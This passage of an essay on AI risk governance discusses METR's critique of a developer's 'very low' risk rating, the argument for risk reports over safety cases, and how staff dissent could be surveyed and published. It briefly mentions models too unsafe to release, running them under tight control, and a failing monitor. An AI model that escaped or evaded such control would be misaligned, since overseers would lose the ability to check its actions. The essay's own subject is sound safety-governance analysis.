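METR mainly objected that the argument didn't support the rating. Some researchers think developers should spend less effort arguing for safety. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published the best-known version of this view in 2025, in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*.

The post's author expects that people writing a safety case will look for reasons to believe the model is safe. The company would probably go ahead even if the case failed, so the writers would mainly face pressure to make it look good. A risk report, in the author's sense, collects the strongest evidence on both sides. It covers incidents, broken commitments and gaps in the evidence, and includes interviews with staff about the risk. It doesn't need a rating.

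The main objection is that developers should have to prove safety, since they can hide evidence that looks bad or not look for it. The author agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but expects the demand to produce bad safety cases and doubts that exposing a bad one would trigger strong action. The demand could also make employees less likely to look for evidence of risk. The author proposes that developers announce when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety. They could also include a safety case in the risk report, where others could criticise it.

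A commenter on the post doubted that the document's name matters, since people who would leave an extreme danger out of a safety case have the same reasons to leave it out of a risk report.

The February chapter supports both the author and the commenter. Anthropic's staff set out to rule something out, told respondents this was their aim, and questioned only the answers that stood in the way. This is the distortion the author feared, but it occurred in a document called a risk report.

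The case also gives some support to requiring developers to prove safety. When METR found that Anthropic hadn't proved its claim, Opus 4.6 had already been on the market for months. A strict rule would have required Anthropic to produce better evidence before release. That need not have taken long, since Anthropic could have repeated the survey with better answer options. However, METR thought the risk was very low, so a rule that kept the model off the market for much longer would have had a downside and little benefit. As the author predicted, a weak argument for safety didn't lead to strong action.

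A crux would have helped whichever kind of document Anthropic wrote. Before running the survey, Anthropic could have committed to a rule such as "If more than two of the 16 put the chance above 10%, we will not rate the risk 'very low'." It could still have questioned surprising answers, but it would have had to explain publicly why it was setting them aside.

The author promised a later post on the downsides of transparency and described one of them. The ideal risk report would come from independent writers who work inside the company with an employee's access. Staff might then share less with each other, because anything that looked bad could be published. Both the company and the public would then know less about the company's risks.

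### Staff who doubt the rating

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. The story drew on more than two dozen sources. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

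Anthropic's latest published rating for misalignment was still "low". The rating and the report can both be right, because the rating covers models that were in use in July and the employees were talking about newer ones. A model may also be too dangerous to release widely but pose much less risk under tight control. Yet four days before Anthropic published the rating, a source had already told Axios of "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers" at the AI labs.

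It is hard to know how common such concern is. "Many employees" could mean 5% of the staff or 60%, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues. Petitions and resignations show that some people feel strongly, but not what a typical colleague thinks. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies backed a petition to the US government in July, according to *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026). In September Fortune (2026) quoted Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, as saying that it and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

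METR's criticism of the February survey should make readers cautious here too. If the opinions of 16 employees couldn't establish that a risk was very low, the opinions of two dozen anonymous sources can't establish that a risk is high.

Companies could give a clearer picture by publishing internal disagreement themselves. Anthropic did so with the pilot in 2025, when it released a critical review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team alongside METR's. It said that the report's writers didn't endorse every concern in the two reviews, and that it preferred publishing promptly to waiting for consensus. In 2026 it gave METR an unpublished internal review of the February chapter. In August the disagreement among senior staff became public only through the Claude model's review.

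A published survey would have to protect its respondents. Committee members at the Federal Reserve objected less once they had an audience, and an employee who gets a private message about an inconvenient answer may feel similar pressure. An outside group could collect the answers before staff saw the official rating, ask everyone the same follow-up questions, and publish the original answers beside the revised ones. The company would receive only the totals, given as ranges wide enough to keep individuals from being identified.

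Employees might still answer strategically, since some own shares in the company and others may want to stop a launch. The results would also depend on who takes part. Fortune (2026) quoted one claim that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", so a survey of mostly junior staff could understate how concerned employees are overall.

The reasons for dissent would often be more useful than the number of dissenters. One engineer who knows that a monitor has been failing should outweigh fifteen colleagues who have never looked at it. In the February survey, staff explained that Opus 4.6 couldn't manage ambiguous week-long tasks and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Anthropic listed these gaps in a table to support its rating. It could also have said that its rating depended on these gaps, and promised to reconsider it when a model first completed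 such a task on its own.
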